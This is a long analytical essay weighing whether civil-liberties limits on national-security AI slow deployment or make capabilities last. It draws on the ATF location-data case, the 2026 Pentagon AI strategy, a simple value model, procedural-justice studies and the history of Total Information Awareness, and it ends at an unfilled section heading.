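# Civil-liberties limits on national security AI: lost speed or lasting capability

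## The question, the two answers, and how a case can test them

Intelligence services, police forces and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intercepted messages, recognise faces, follow people's movements and suggest targets. In democracies they do this under rules that protect privacy and other civil liberties. A service may need a judge's approval before it collects data, or it may have to use the data only for the purpose it declared beforehand. Auditors may check its searches afterwards, and a legislature may ban a technique. A civil-liberties constraint is any rule that limits how a state may collect, search or act on information about people.

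Complying with civil-liberties limits on AI takes time, and the limits rule out some uses. Officials and scholars disagree about what security services get in return. Some argue that the limits mainly slow deployment, which benefits rivals who have no such rules. Others argue that they protect what a capability needs over the long term: lawful access to data, allies who share intelligence, and technology firms and staff who are willing to work with the state. This disagreement is only about the effects on security. Someone may think the limits weaken security and still want them because they value privacy for its own sake.

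### Lawful, and still not accepted

Legality is whether the law in force allows an action. Legitimacy is people's belief that an institution has the right to exercise its power and deserves cooperation. Philosophers call this the descriptive sense of legitimacy. In the normative sense, a power is legitimate only if a good justification for it exists, whatever people think. The descriptive sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought that faith in a social order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. The political theorist David Beetham objected that belief alone is not a sufficient test, and that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of the beliefs people hold. His objection matters for secret programmes because citizens who have never heard of a programme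 have no opinion of it, yet it may offend standards they already hold, and their trust may drop once they find out.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the US agency that enforces gun laws, gave up a surveillance tool in June 2026 although the Supreme Court had never ruled against tools of that type. The tool, Webloc, shows which mobile phones were in a given area at a given time. It is not an AI system, but it supplies location records, which are typical of the data that security AI works on. Its vendor, Penlink, gets the records from phone apps and advertising networks. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get a suspect's past movements from a phone company, but it had never ruled on records that the government buys, so agencies bought them without a warrant.

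*ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (Tau and Richer, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that a Republican congressman and a Democratic senator objected to the tool, Webloc, and counted more than 300 warrantless searches with it. In one arson case, a prosecutor and a judge also had doubts, and the investigators had to get a traditional court order for cell tower records. A Webloc search starts from a place, so it also picks up the phones of people whom nobody suspects. A poll from the same month suggests that this goes beyond what most Americans accept. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 adult citizens, 6% found it always acceptable for the government to monitor a citizen's location by GPS, 60% accepted it only when the person is under criminal investigation, and 22% never accepted it.

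The example is imperfect. The ATF told the reporters that the tool "does not meet our needs", which would be a sufficient explanation if true. The prosecutor and the judge had legal concerns, so doubts about legality are hard to separate from doubts about legitimacy. Tau and Richer also noted that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security still buy location data. FBI director Kash Patel had told senators in March that the bureau's purchases of commercial data were lawful and had produced valuable intelligence, but the bureau pointed out that his answer did not mention location data, according to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*. Senator Ron Wyden called the practice a violation of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, while Senator Tom Cotton defended it as fair game (The Washington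 Times, 2026).

Three days after the ATF story appeared, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police had conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired a robbery suspect's location data from Google. Google had handed over the records under a warrant, not sold them. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the privacy scholar Solove (2026) answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the government may still buy such data from brokers.

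Advisers to the US intelligence services had seen the gap between law and acceptance some years before. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, set up a panel on commercially available data and released its report in June 2023 (ODNI, *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information*, 2023). The panel observed that no government could ever have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones have had this effect anyway (quoted in IAPP, *U.S. intelligence agencies are purchasing consumer data*). It added that the services cannot willingly ignore the result. Baumohl's *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (2023) highlights a more basic finding, that the agencies did not know how much of this data they were buying or what they were doing with it.

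### What security AI needs, and who can limit it

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed the main requirements for military AI as computing infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent, with further support from allies and partners. Intelligence and police agencies need much the same things, plus a law authorising them to collect the data.

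Some inputs to national security AI are much easier to lose than others. The US military owns the records of two decades of its own operations, and no outsider can take them back. Messages, bank records and phone locations belong to companies or foreign governments, and an intelligence service gets them only for as long as the law allows it or the owner agrees. The best models come from private firms, so it matters whether the state can compel a firm to cooperate under legal penalty or must rely on the firm choosing to help. A phone company under a valid order has to hand over data even if it objects to the programme, but an AI developer negotiating a contract can walk away. Engineers can resign, and allies can attach conditions to what they share.

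Several kinds of institution impose the limits. Courts approve surveillance in advance. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does this for foreign intelligence, mostly in secret. Review boards examine programmes that are already running. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) depends on members who can criticise a president without losing their posts. President Trump fired two members without cause, and the firings were still the subject of a court case in November 2026 (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Legislatures can pass a law with a sunset, a date on which it expires unless they renew it. Section 702, the US law that requires providers to hand over communications of foreigners located abroad, has a sunset, and it lapsed in June 2026 while collection continued.

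### The argument for speed

The January 2026 memorandum from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to the Pentagon's senior leadership is the plainest official statement of the speed position, which it sums up as "speed wins". It argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that commercial models improve so fast that a force working with models "months or years old" is already behind. It adds that forces learn by using the systems, so whoever fields them first also improves them first, and a force that starts late falls behind by more than the months it missed. Hegseth concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, made the same point to the press in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: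 "Speed defines victory in the AI era."

The best-known item in the strategy is its 30-day target for deploying new models. Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables" deployment within 30 days, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. This does not require the department to field every new model within a month, but commentators have described it as a rule. *The 30-Day problem*, an essay by Enow, an Oxford student of public policy, describes a requirement to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, a summary of a Harvard debate, refers to "mandatory 30-day deployment".

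Most of the obstacles the memorandum targets are administrative, such as security approvals for new software, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements, but only those that do not come from a statute, so acts of Congress on surveillance and privacy stay in force. Two provisions come closer to civil liberties. One requires any office that refuses a data request from the AI office to justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that, in a speech that month, Hegseth complained of data locked behind legal "stove pipes" and called the hoarding of data a national security risk.

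The other provision is an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a product for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the supplier. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put a standard version of the clause into every contract for AI services, and it was central to the department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the speech, Hegseth similarly defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the laws that govern it. If legality is the only test, the ATF's tool would have been acceptable as long as no law forbade it.

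Students at Harvard's Kennedy School argued both sides of the strategy in the debate that the Belfer Center summarised. The team in favour held that technological inferiority is the greatest danger, and that a first-mover advantage could be so large that the country cannot wait for good legislation. Their opponents replied that winning a race does not by itself make anyone safer, and that acceleration needs governance, supply chains and legal authority. Neither side could say how much harm a given delay does. The unclassified memorandum has no estimate either, and without one, the need for speed is not enough to show that any particular constraint does too much harm.

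### The argument for durability

Durability is how long a capability keeps the data, partners, suppliers and legal authority it needs. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress created to advise on AI and defence, made an early case for it. Its 2021 final report mostly called for moving faster, but Chapter 8, *Upholding Democratic Values*, insisted that new state powers need "wise restraints" if citizens are to see them as legitimate. The commissioners wrote that the government must preserve its ability to use AI for security by making sure the use is "effective, legitimate, and lawful". They listed legitimacy and lawfulness as separate conditions, unlike the Pentagon's later formula. They also warned that border agencies must keep automated screening from singling people out by race or religion if they want to sustain public support.

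They also declined to specify every limit, and asked for AI systems that audit other systems, public reporting on government use of AI, ways for people to seek redress, and stronger oversight.

The chapter offers little evidence for its claim that public trust depends on assurance about privacy and civil rights, and it has no case in which an agency lost a capability because it lost public trust. It is also mostly about American citizens. Enow extends the claim to firms and allies, arguing that democratic institutions produced the commercial AI sector on which the Pentagon now relies, and that democratic allies share data because they trust each other's systems of government. That is plausible, but the essay names no ally that started or stopped sharing data because of a legal safeguard.

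A constraint could make a capability last in two ways. The first is legal. If a programme stays within clear rules, a court is less likely to strike it down, and the service keeps its authority and its data. This can happen without any change in public opinion. The second is through legitimacy. It works only if people know about the constraint, trust the service more because of it, and therefore give help that the service cannot get in another way. That last condition fails if the state can compel a firm to help or can choose among several suppliers.

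### A model of the trade-off

A small calculation puts both positions on one scale. Suppose a capability is worth v in each year that a service has it. Later years count for less than earlier ones, at a discount rate r. There is also a yearly chance h that the service loses access for good, because a court rules against it, a supplier leaves or an ally stops sharing. Strictly, h is a rate: at 0.15, access lasts a little under seven years on average. The value of year t then shrinks by a factor e^(−rt) for discounting and by e^(−ht) for the chance that access has already gone. The sum over all future years is

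v / (r + h)

Now add a constraint. It delays the start by d years, cuts the yearly value by a share s, and lowers the chance of loss from h to h'. The value becomes

v(1 − s)e^(−rd) / (r + h')

The fraction is the speed lost divided by the durability gained. The speed lost is the deployment or use that a constraint delays, reduces or prevents.

In an example with v = 1, r = 0.05, h = 0.15, h' = 0.05, d = 1 and s = 0.1, the constraint delays the capability by a year, reduces its yearly value by a tenth, and cuts the chance of loss from 15% to 5% a year. The capability is worth 1/0.20, or 5.0, without the constraint and 0.9 × 0.951/0.10, or about 8.6, with it. The constraint would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of loss only to about 12%. But if h were below about 0.067, or roughly one loss in fifteen years, and h' stayed at 0.05, the capability would be worth more without the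 constraint.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate, r. A rate of 0.5 fits a situation where early capability matters most, such as a war or a race that somebody will soon win. At that rate, a year's delay removes about 40% of the value, so the unconstrained capability is worth about 1.5 and the constrained one about 1.0. Even a constraint that removed all risk of loss would raise the constrained figure only to 1.1. With the other numbers unchanged, the unconstrained capability becomes worth more than the constrained one at a discount rate a little above 0.2.

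The formula treats every loss as final, which favours the constraint. A service can often replace a lost supplier, partner or legal authority. If a replacement arrives after 1/q years on average, the value without the constraint rises to v(r + q) / (r(r + q + h)). The value with the constraint is the same expression with h' in place of h, multiplied by (1 − s)e^(−rd).

| Assumptions | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
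|---|---|---|
| r = 0.05, loss is permanent | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| r = 0.5, loss is permanent | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| r = 0.05, replacement takes one year on average | 17.5 | 16.3 |

If replacement takes a year, the constraint is the worse option even at the low discount rate. The two columns are equal at about two years.

These numbers are invented for illustration, and the model leaves things out. A service may lose access in a crisis, when a year is worth far more than v. A badly written rule may raise the chance of loss, for instance by driving away an ally who needs quick answers. Still, the calculation shows where the two camps differ. People who favour speed believe that r is high, that delays are long, or that anything lost is easy to replace. People who favour durability believe that h is high without constraints, that constraints lower it a good deal, and that replacement is slow.

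### What to ask of a case

Real cases seldom yield values for r or h, but they can show which way the quantities lean. Four questions do most of the work:

- What did the constraint delay, reduce or prevent? Slow contracting or poor software can hold a system up for years, and that time does not belong on the constraint's bill.
- What access did the service keep or lose, and for how long? This covers data, suppliers, staff, allies and legal authority.
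- Was substitution easy? A service that replaced a lost source within weeks lost little, however loud the scandal.
- What else could explain the outcome? Budgets, a change of government, a diplomatic quarrel or a tool that never worked well can all end a programme that also had a civil-liberties problem.

The ATF case fits the durability view but is weak evidence for it. The agency lost one tool, which it said it did not need. In the arson case, investigators used a court order for tower records in place of the purchased data, so substitution was possible, but nobody reported how long it took or whether the records were as good. The rival explanation, that Webloc performed poorly, also remains open.

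Many of the best-documented cases, like this one, involve the data and partnerships that security AI needs, but no AI system. They bear on AI only as far as AI needs the same inputs, which is clearer for data than for models. The sample is also skewed, because a programme that ends in scandal produces hearings, court rulings and press reports, while a secret programme that ran for twenty years without limits or trouble may leave no public record. An ally who kept sharing because the rules were reassuring may leave none either. Counting public failures therefore exaggerates how often unconstrained programmes fail and misses much of the good that constraints may do.

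## What experiments and surveys show about legitimacy and cooperation

Civil-liberties limits can make a capability last through legitimacy only if people cooperate more with institutions they think behave fairly. Psychologists and criminologists have studied that link for decades, mostly in policing. Almost none of this work involves AI, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of the durability argument's claim about trust.

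### Fairness against fear and gain

The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues compare two accounts of why people help the police. On the instrumental account, people weigh costs and benefits, so they might report a suspicious neighbour because they fear punishment, want a safer street, or hope to spare their community heavier policing. On the normative account, they help because they believe the police have a right to expect it. Tyler holds that the normative motive is usually stronger. In a review of the research, Tyler (2015) concluded that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as much as worry about punishment does.

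On this theory, legitimacy comes largely from procedural justice, meaning that the people affected see their treatment and the decision-making as fair. Researchers usually divide it into four parts: officers let people speak before deciding, apply the rules neutrally, treat people with dignity, and show that their motives are trustworthy. The theory holds that fair conduct makes people feel fairly treated, that this feeling raises legitimacy, and that legitimacy brings cooperation. Any of these three claims could be false even if the others are true.

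Tips matter more in counterterrorism than in ordinary policing because plots are rare and hard to distinguish from ordinary activity. Harsh measures can also backfire. *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq, 2010) cites an analysis by the criminologist Gary LaFree and others of six British interventions in Northern Ireland. One military operation reduced later attacks, two measures had no significant effect, and two led to significantly more violence. LaFree's team suggested that wrongful arrests and internment without trial had reduced British legitimacy, but it did not measure legitimacy directly.

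### Muslim communities in New York and London

Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq tested whether the theory holds for terrorism, where religion or politics might matter more than fairness. Between March and June 2009, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 300 Muslims in New York City, in English, Bengali, Urdu or Arabic. The response rate was 47%. The survey covered religion, politics, and views of the police and the terrorist threat. It also measured general willingness to cooperate and willingness to report specific things to the police. On the first measure, 68% said they were likely to attend a voluntary FBI interview, for example. On the second, 96% said they would probably report a person overheard discussing a plan to plant explosives, but only 48% would report someone who left a mosque without explanation.

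The researchers then used regression to estimate how each attitude was related to cooperation, holding the others constant. They reported standardised coefficients, which show the change in cooperation, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in an attitude. The strongest predictor of general willingness to help was how fairly people thought the police carried out their policies (0.27). Believing that society discriminates against Muslims was associated with less willingness (−0.22). Religious practice, the perceived seriousness of the threat and the perceived effectiveness of the police were not significant predictors.

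Reporting a threat is closer to what an intelligence service wants. The best predictor of willingness to report was identification with America (0.28), followed by a preference for order over freedom (0.25), although the paper's summary calls procedural justice the primary factor. Fairness in how the police treat people had almost no separate effect (0.07). Whether people thought the government considered their community's views when it made counterterrorism policy mattered more (0.19). All the factors together explained 23% of the variation in willingness to report, and the fairness measures alone explained 9%.

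The findings about secret surveillance fit poorly with the durability view. About half of those interviewed believed the police sometimes or often monitored mosques electronically, and about half believed the police listened to calls or read emails in the community. People who held these beliefs were no less willing to cooperate than people who did not. Believing in covert surveillance was also not strongly linked to rating the police as unfair, while public searches and harassment had a clearer link. Data-driven security work resembles covert surveillance, since people in a database seldom meet anyone who could treat them rudely.

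When Tyler and colleagues combined public and covert policing into one measure, heavier policing was associated with lower legitimacy and cooperation among people who did not think terrorism was a serious threat (a correlation of −0.26). Among those who did, the correlation was close to zero. Intrusion may therefore reduce support mainly among people who doubt that it is necessary. The interviews also took place before protests over the New York police department's surveillance of Muslims in 2011. When the department later disbanded the unit responsible, Good Authority's *Why the NYPD’s decision to drop a unit that spies on Muslims* drew on its author's national survey of Muslim Americans to argue that the decision could help counterterrorism. That is a forecast from survey data and does not show that tips increased.

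Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer repeated the survey in London in February and March 2010, again with 300 telephone interviews. *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing* (2011) reports that perceived fairness predicted both kinds of cooperation better than the perceived effectiveness of the police or the severity of the threat. Fairness mattered whether or not people thought the police had a right to be obeyed, and this measure of legitimacy did not correlate with cooperation. In New York, too, part of the effect of fairness did not depend on legitimacy, and Tyler and colleagues called the role of legitimacy more problematic than in studies of ordinary crime. *Promoting Muslims’ cooperation with police in counter-terrorism* (2017) also reports a positive association between perceived fairness and cooperation, in a survey of 800 Muslims in Australia.

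All of these surveys recorded what people said they would do. Tyler and colleagues acknowledged that they did not measure actual cooperation or its value to the police, but pointed to earlier research in which stated intentions correlated with later behaviour. That research is less reassuring here than it would be for a survey about voting plans, because a Muslim New Yorker has good reason to sound helpful when a stranger phones with questions about terrorism. Researchers also cannot easily compare the answers with what people do, because hardly anyone ever overhears a bomb plot.

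### Three trials with real officers

A survey can show that two attitudes are correlated. To find out whether fairer conduct has any effect, researchers need to change the conduct and keep everything else the same. Several police forces have let them run such experiments.

The best known of these trials took place in Queensland, Australia, between December 2009 and June 2010. Police there stop drivers at roadblocks for random breath tests, which ordinarily take less than 20 seconds. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 roadblock operations, half to the usual procedure and half to a longer script. Officers using the script told each driver that the stop was random, explained why they were worried about drink-driving, asked for the driver's views on policing, and thanked the driver. Every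 driver in the study got a questionnaire to post back.

Drivers who heard the script rated the police as fairer and were more satisfied, but the differences were small. Satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher and self-reported compliance during the stop was 0.07 higher. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, an entry in a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes, 17.4% of drivers in the script group said the stop had changed their view of the police, against 12.5% in the other group. Drivers were not asked whether their view had improved or worsened. The response rate was 13.2%, and the trial did not measure later behaviour.

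Scottish police tried to repeat the result during a Christmas road safety campaign in 2013–14. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly assigned one unit in each pair to the treatment. Scottish police are not allowed to breath-test drivers at random, so the stops were longer and more varied than in Queensland. For this reason, and because officers had objected to a fixed script, the treatment was a list of key messages and a leaflet explaining the campaign.

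After the change, drivers' ratings of the stops improved in the units that carried on as usual but not in the units with the new messages, the opposite of the intended result. Relative to the comparison units, perceived fairness and satisfaction fell, though these differences were significant only at the 10% level. The treatment had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on legitimacy. Drivers returned only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires, or 6.6%.

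MacQueen and Bradford could not explain the result from their data, but they suggested several possible reasons. Scottish officers already talked to drivers and explained themselves, and at least 80% of answers about the stops were on the positive side of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The additional messages may have lengthened the stops or made officers sound as if they were reading from a form. A procedure that worked slightly in one place did slight harm in another. An agency that only adds a notice or a complaints leaflet to an existing programme should not count on gaining trust from it.

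The third trial changed the officers' conduct much more. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, chose 120 high-crime residential streets, 40 each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They paired 28 patrol officers by background and randomly picked one of each pair for 40 hours of training in procedural justice. The other officers got a half-day of training in patrol tactics. They randomly assigned each street to one group or the other for nine months.

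Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along on 129 shifts. They rated the trained officers 0.39 standard deviations fairer overall and found them disrespectful much less often. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. During the trial, crime reports were 14% lower on their streets than on the other streets, after adjusting for earlier crime levels. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant in the six months after the trial, and emergency calls from residents did not fall significantly in either period.

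Researchers surveyed residents door to door before and after the trial. On the streets with trained officers, fewer residents came to see the police as harassing people or using too much force. But their ratings of police fairness and legitimacy did not change detectably, either for the street or for the city as a whole. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their results do not support Tyler's theory that fair treatment leads to legitimacy.

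There are reasons for caution about both the legitimacy and the crime results. Trained officers accounted for only about half of police time on the treated streets, so residents still met untrained officers answering emergency calls, which may have diluted any effect on legitimacy. The pandemic interrupted the work in Houston and reduced the final survey there to 109 people. The crime figure comes from reports that officers write, and officers who make fewer arrests may write fewer reports. Weisburd and colleagues considered this explanation and pointed out that the reduction in crime was larger in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests.

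### Does perceived fairness cause cooperation?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (Telep also worked on the three-city trial) had raised a more general objection in 2017. People who think the police are fair also tend to see them as legitimate and to obey the law, but that does not show that making the police fairer would make anyone more law-abiding. The influence might run the other way, since someone who already respects the police may see a brusque traffic stop as fair, while someone who distrusts them takes offence at the same words. Officers may also be politer to people who obey them. A third factor, such as general satisfaction with one's country, may also raise all the ratings together. The New York data fit this third explanation quite well, since identification with America was among the strongest predictors of both legitimacy and willingness to report.

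Nagin and Telep (2020) revisited the question with newer evidence in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and reached a similar conclusion on crime. They remained sceptical that fair treatment reduces serious offences against people and property, but they did not want police to abandon it. Their "revisionist perspective" was that fair treatment has social value in its own right, and that its defenders should promise less about its effect on compliance. By the same reasoning, a legislature can have good reasons to require fair surveillance rules even if those rules don't bring in more tips.

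Tyler has answered that experiments in other fields, together with the existing causal studies of policing, are enough to justify reform. Other researchers have tested the objection directly. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, added a fictional police encounter to a survey that followed the same people over time, which can separate their earlier attitudes from their reaction to the encounter. Posch, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, concluded that most of the causal evidence agrees with the theory. In that work, a felt duty to obey affected whether people complied with the law, while sharing the police's values affected whether they were willing to cooperate. A security service that relies on volunteers needs people to share its aims, because a felt duty to obey will not produce many volunteers.

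*Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, an article on applying procedural justice in psychiatric services, summarises a meta-analysis that pools the results of 28 studies of police training with some element of procedural justice. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 1.5 means the odds of a good outcome were 50% higher.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | Evaluations | Significant? |
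|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling fairly treated | 1.47 | 14 | yes |
| Compliance and cooperation | 1.62 | 8 | yes |
| Satisfaction and confidence | 1.75 | 29 | yes |
| Legitimacy | 1.58 | 7 | no (p = 0.148) |

The estimated effect on legitimacy is about as large as the others, but it rests on seven evaluations that evidently disagree or are small, so the true effect could be zero or substantial. The evidence for an effect on cooperation is stronger, although it comes from only eight evaluations. Together with the London survey and the three-city trial, these results suggest that decent treatment by officers can win some cooperation in the short run. There is only weak evidence that it builds the lasting belief in the institution that a service would need to get through a scandal.

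The critical essay *The limits of procedural justice* objects that even if researchers find tactics that get people to comply, somebody still has to ask whether the tactics are morally right. An agency could raise its measured legitimacy by training its staff to be courteous and explaining itself well, without placing any limit on a programme that the public would reject if it knew the details.

### How people behave when they think someone is watching

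Surveillance may reduce cooperation. It may also lead people to change what they read, say or do because they think the state may be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The New York survey has some evidence of this. Because of concerns about law enforcement, 26% of respondents said they had changed their travel "somewhat" or "a great deal", 22% how they dressed in public, 20% their attendance at group prayers, and 17% their everyday activities. Yet people who reported such changes were neither more nor less willing to help the police once the researchers took the other factors into account.

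In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the first of Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance appeared. Traffic dropped at once, and its trend changed from rising to falling. The study measured behaviour rather than survey answers, so readers had no reason to say what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

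However, the design dates the change but does not show who stopped reading or why. Monthly totals give few data points, and news can move them a great deal. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for instance, may have sent many people to articles on terrorism just before the disclosures, and some decline would have followed even without them. Penney compared the results with traffic to other groups of articles, which helps rule out a general fall in Wikipedia reading but not a loss of interest in terrorism in particular.

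Even taken at face value, the finding settles little about durability. If innocent readers avoid certain subjects, the public loses something important to democracy, but an intelligence service loses data only if its targets also change their behaviour, which page views cannot show. The service might even find its targets more easily if casual readers stayed away.

### What the public says about security data and AI

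Surveys on AI in national security are newer, and they ask whether people accept its use, not whether they would help the agencies that use it. In the United Kingdom, a 2025 study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, examined public attitudes to national security data processing, including processing by machine. It found that more people supported than opposed the agencies processing their data, even data as sensitive as identifiable medical records. Americans were less permissive when YouGov asked them in 2026 about GPS monitoring of citizens.

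The two results are largely compatible. An agency analysing a large dataset for security purposes sounds more abstract than a government following one citizen's movements, and the surveys came from countries with different intelligence laws. But the results show how much answers depend on the question. A speed advocate could cite the British figures as proof that the public already accepts broad use, and a defender of constraints could reply that people accept it because they assume strict rules are in force. To tell these readings apart, a survey would have to describe the same AI system to randomly chosen groups, with its safeguards for some and without them for others, and compare acceptance rates.

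Even then, it is uncertain how much public acceptance affects what a security service can do. Most people in a database never get to choose whether to be in it, so their disapproval doesn't hinder a programme until it reaches a court, a legislature or a company that can refuse.

### From individuals to firms, allies and parliaments

Nearly all of this evidence is about individuals and police officers, while the durability argument is mostly about firms, allied services and parliaments, which make decisions differently. A firm weighs revenue, its reputation, the risk of lawsuits and sometimes the objections of its engineers. Pollsters have also begun to survey engineers about military work. An allied service has to obey its own courts but also needs the intelligence it gets in return, so it may keep sharing with a partner it distrusts. Members of a parliament answer to voters and party leaders.

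The New York result on policy-making may carry over to companies and allies better than the findings on roadside courtesy, which has no obvious counterpart between two intelligence agencies. People in New York were more willing to report threats when they thought the government had listened to their community before it set the rules, and a company or an ally can also ask whether it had a say. Nobody has tested whether the effect holds for organisations.

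Averages are also a poor guide when only a few parties matter. A police force can lose the goodwill of a tenth of its public and still get plenty of calls. But a military that depends on three or four AI developers, or an intelligence service that gets most of its information about a region from one ally, can lose a great deal if one of them refuses to cooperate. Researchers cannot randomly assign allies or suppliers to fair and unfair treatment, so evidence about them must come from what particular governments and companies did.

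## Secret data programs in the United States: Total Information Awareness and the telephone records program

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government started two large data programmes without seeking public consent. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research project on finding terrorists in databases, and it relied on early versions of the pattern recognition and machine translation that AI now performs. The telephone records programme was a secret archive of Americans' call records. It involved little AI, but security AI works on this kind of data. Both programmes lost their funding or legal authority, partly because of a public outcry.

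### Total Information Awareness

John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, proposed Total Information Awareness (TIA) in October 2001 to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. He reasoned that the September 11 hijackers had left traces when they bought plane tickets, used credit cards, made calls and took flying lessons. He wanted software that would search government and private databases for such traces and warn of an attack.

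DARPA put John Poindexter in charge of a new Information Awareness Office in early 2002. The Congressional Research Service's March 2003 report, *Total Information Awareness Programs*, lists 16 research projects there, for which DARPA had requested $137.5 million that year. One aimed to recognise people at a distance by face or gait, and another to find links between people, places and events in intelligence messages. DARPA tested its tools on invented data and on data that intelligence agencies could already use lawfully.

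The analysis also raised doubts about whether the idea could work. In its example, a database has a million entries, 5,000 of which belong to terrorists. Software that catches 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else produces 300,000 suspects, of whom only 1,500 are terrorists. Investigators would have to check 200 people for each terrorist they found. The example was generous to the program, because the government had dismissed an estimate of 5,000 al-Qaeda members in the country as too high. DARPA replied that it would narrow its searches with templates drawn from past attacks and check every suspect in several ways.

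Poindexter had first planned to classify TIA, but the project went ahead in the open, which helped attract new ideas but also let critics see it. In late 2002 a column in The New York Times attacked the plan as Orwellian and reminded readers that Poindexter had overseen secret missile sales to Iran in the 1980s. Early in 2003 Congress demanded a detailed report and restricted any deployment against Americans. By May, when DARPA delivered its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the project had been renamed the Terrorism Information Awareness Program. In July the press discovered that Poindexter's office was also studying a market in which analysts would bet on likely attacks, and he resigned the next month.

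Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness in September 2003 and closed the office that ran it. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition, said, "The lights are out" (Government Executive, *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003).

### What survived under classified budgets

The same law let part of the work continue. As printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), it bars spending on TIA or any successor but exempts certain analysis tools, described in a classified annex, for foreign counterterrorism intelligence. Agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. In IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA*, privacy lawyer David Sobel warned that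 closing the office does not stop the government's data-mining efforts but "drives them underground."

Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006) drew on documents and intelligence sources to show that two main components of Total Information Awareness (TIA) had moved to a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The core prototype, which a contractor had been building for $19 million, became "Basketball". A tool for anticipating attacks became "Topsail", and a contractor won another $3.7 million for it in October 2005.

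The NSA unit also took over TIA's test network, where agencies tried out tools with real intelligence. The network had 320 users by August 2003. Harris reported in Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) that the unit renamed the network and kept to its schedule of experiments. But the unit dropped a multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protections, and it dropped audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users.

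This history is evidence against the simple claim that a capability cannot last without legitimacy. Congress and the press firmly rejected TIA, yet key tools had a new sponsor by the end of the year. Replacement took a few months, far less than the roughly two years at which the example constraint in the trade-off model became worthwhile. The backlash did more lasting harm to the privacy research than to the search tools. The NSA also already had an alternative. Its research unit had awarded $64 million in contracts for a similar programme in September 2002, and Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed out that Congress had left that programme running.

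Still, the TIA tools survived only in part. Congress had authorised their continued use, which gave them a legal basis even without public support, but the law barred agencies from using them on Americans, whose purchases and travel Poindexter had hoped to search. By February 2006, Topsail was about to end for lack of funds. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said TIA tools had shown interrogators at Guantánamo Bay hidden links between detainees, but the public accounts describe no attack that the tools stopped.

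### How secrecy gave the phone programme a fast start

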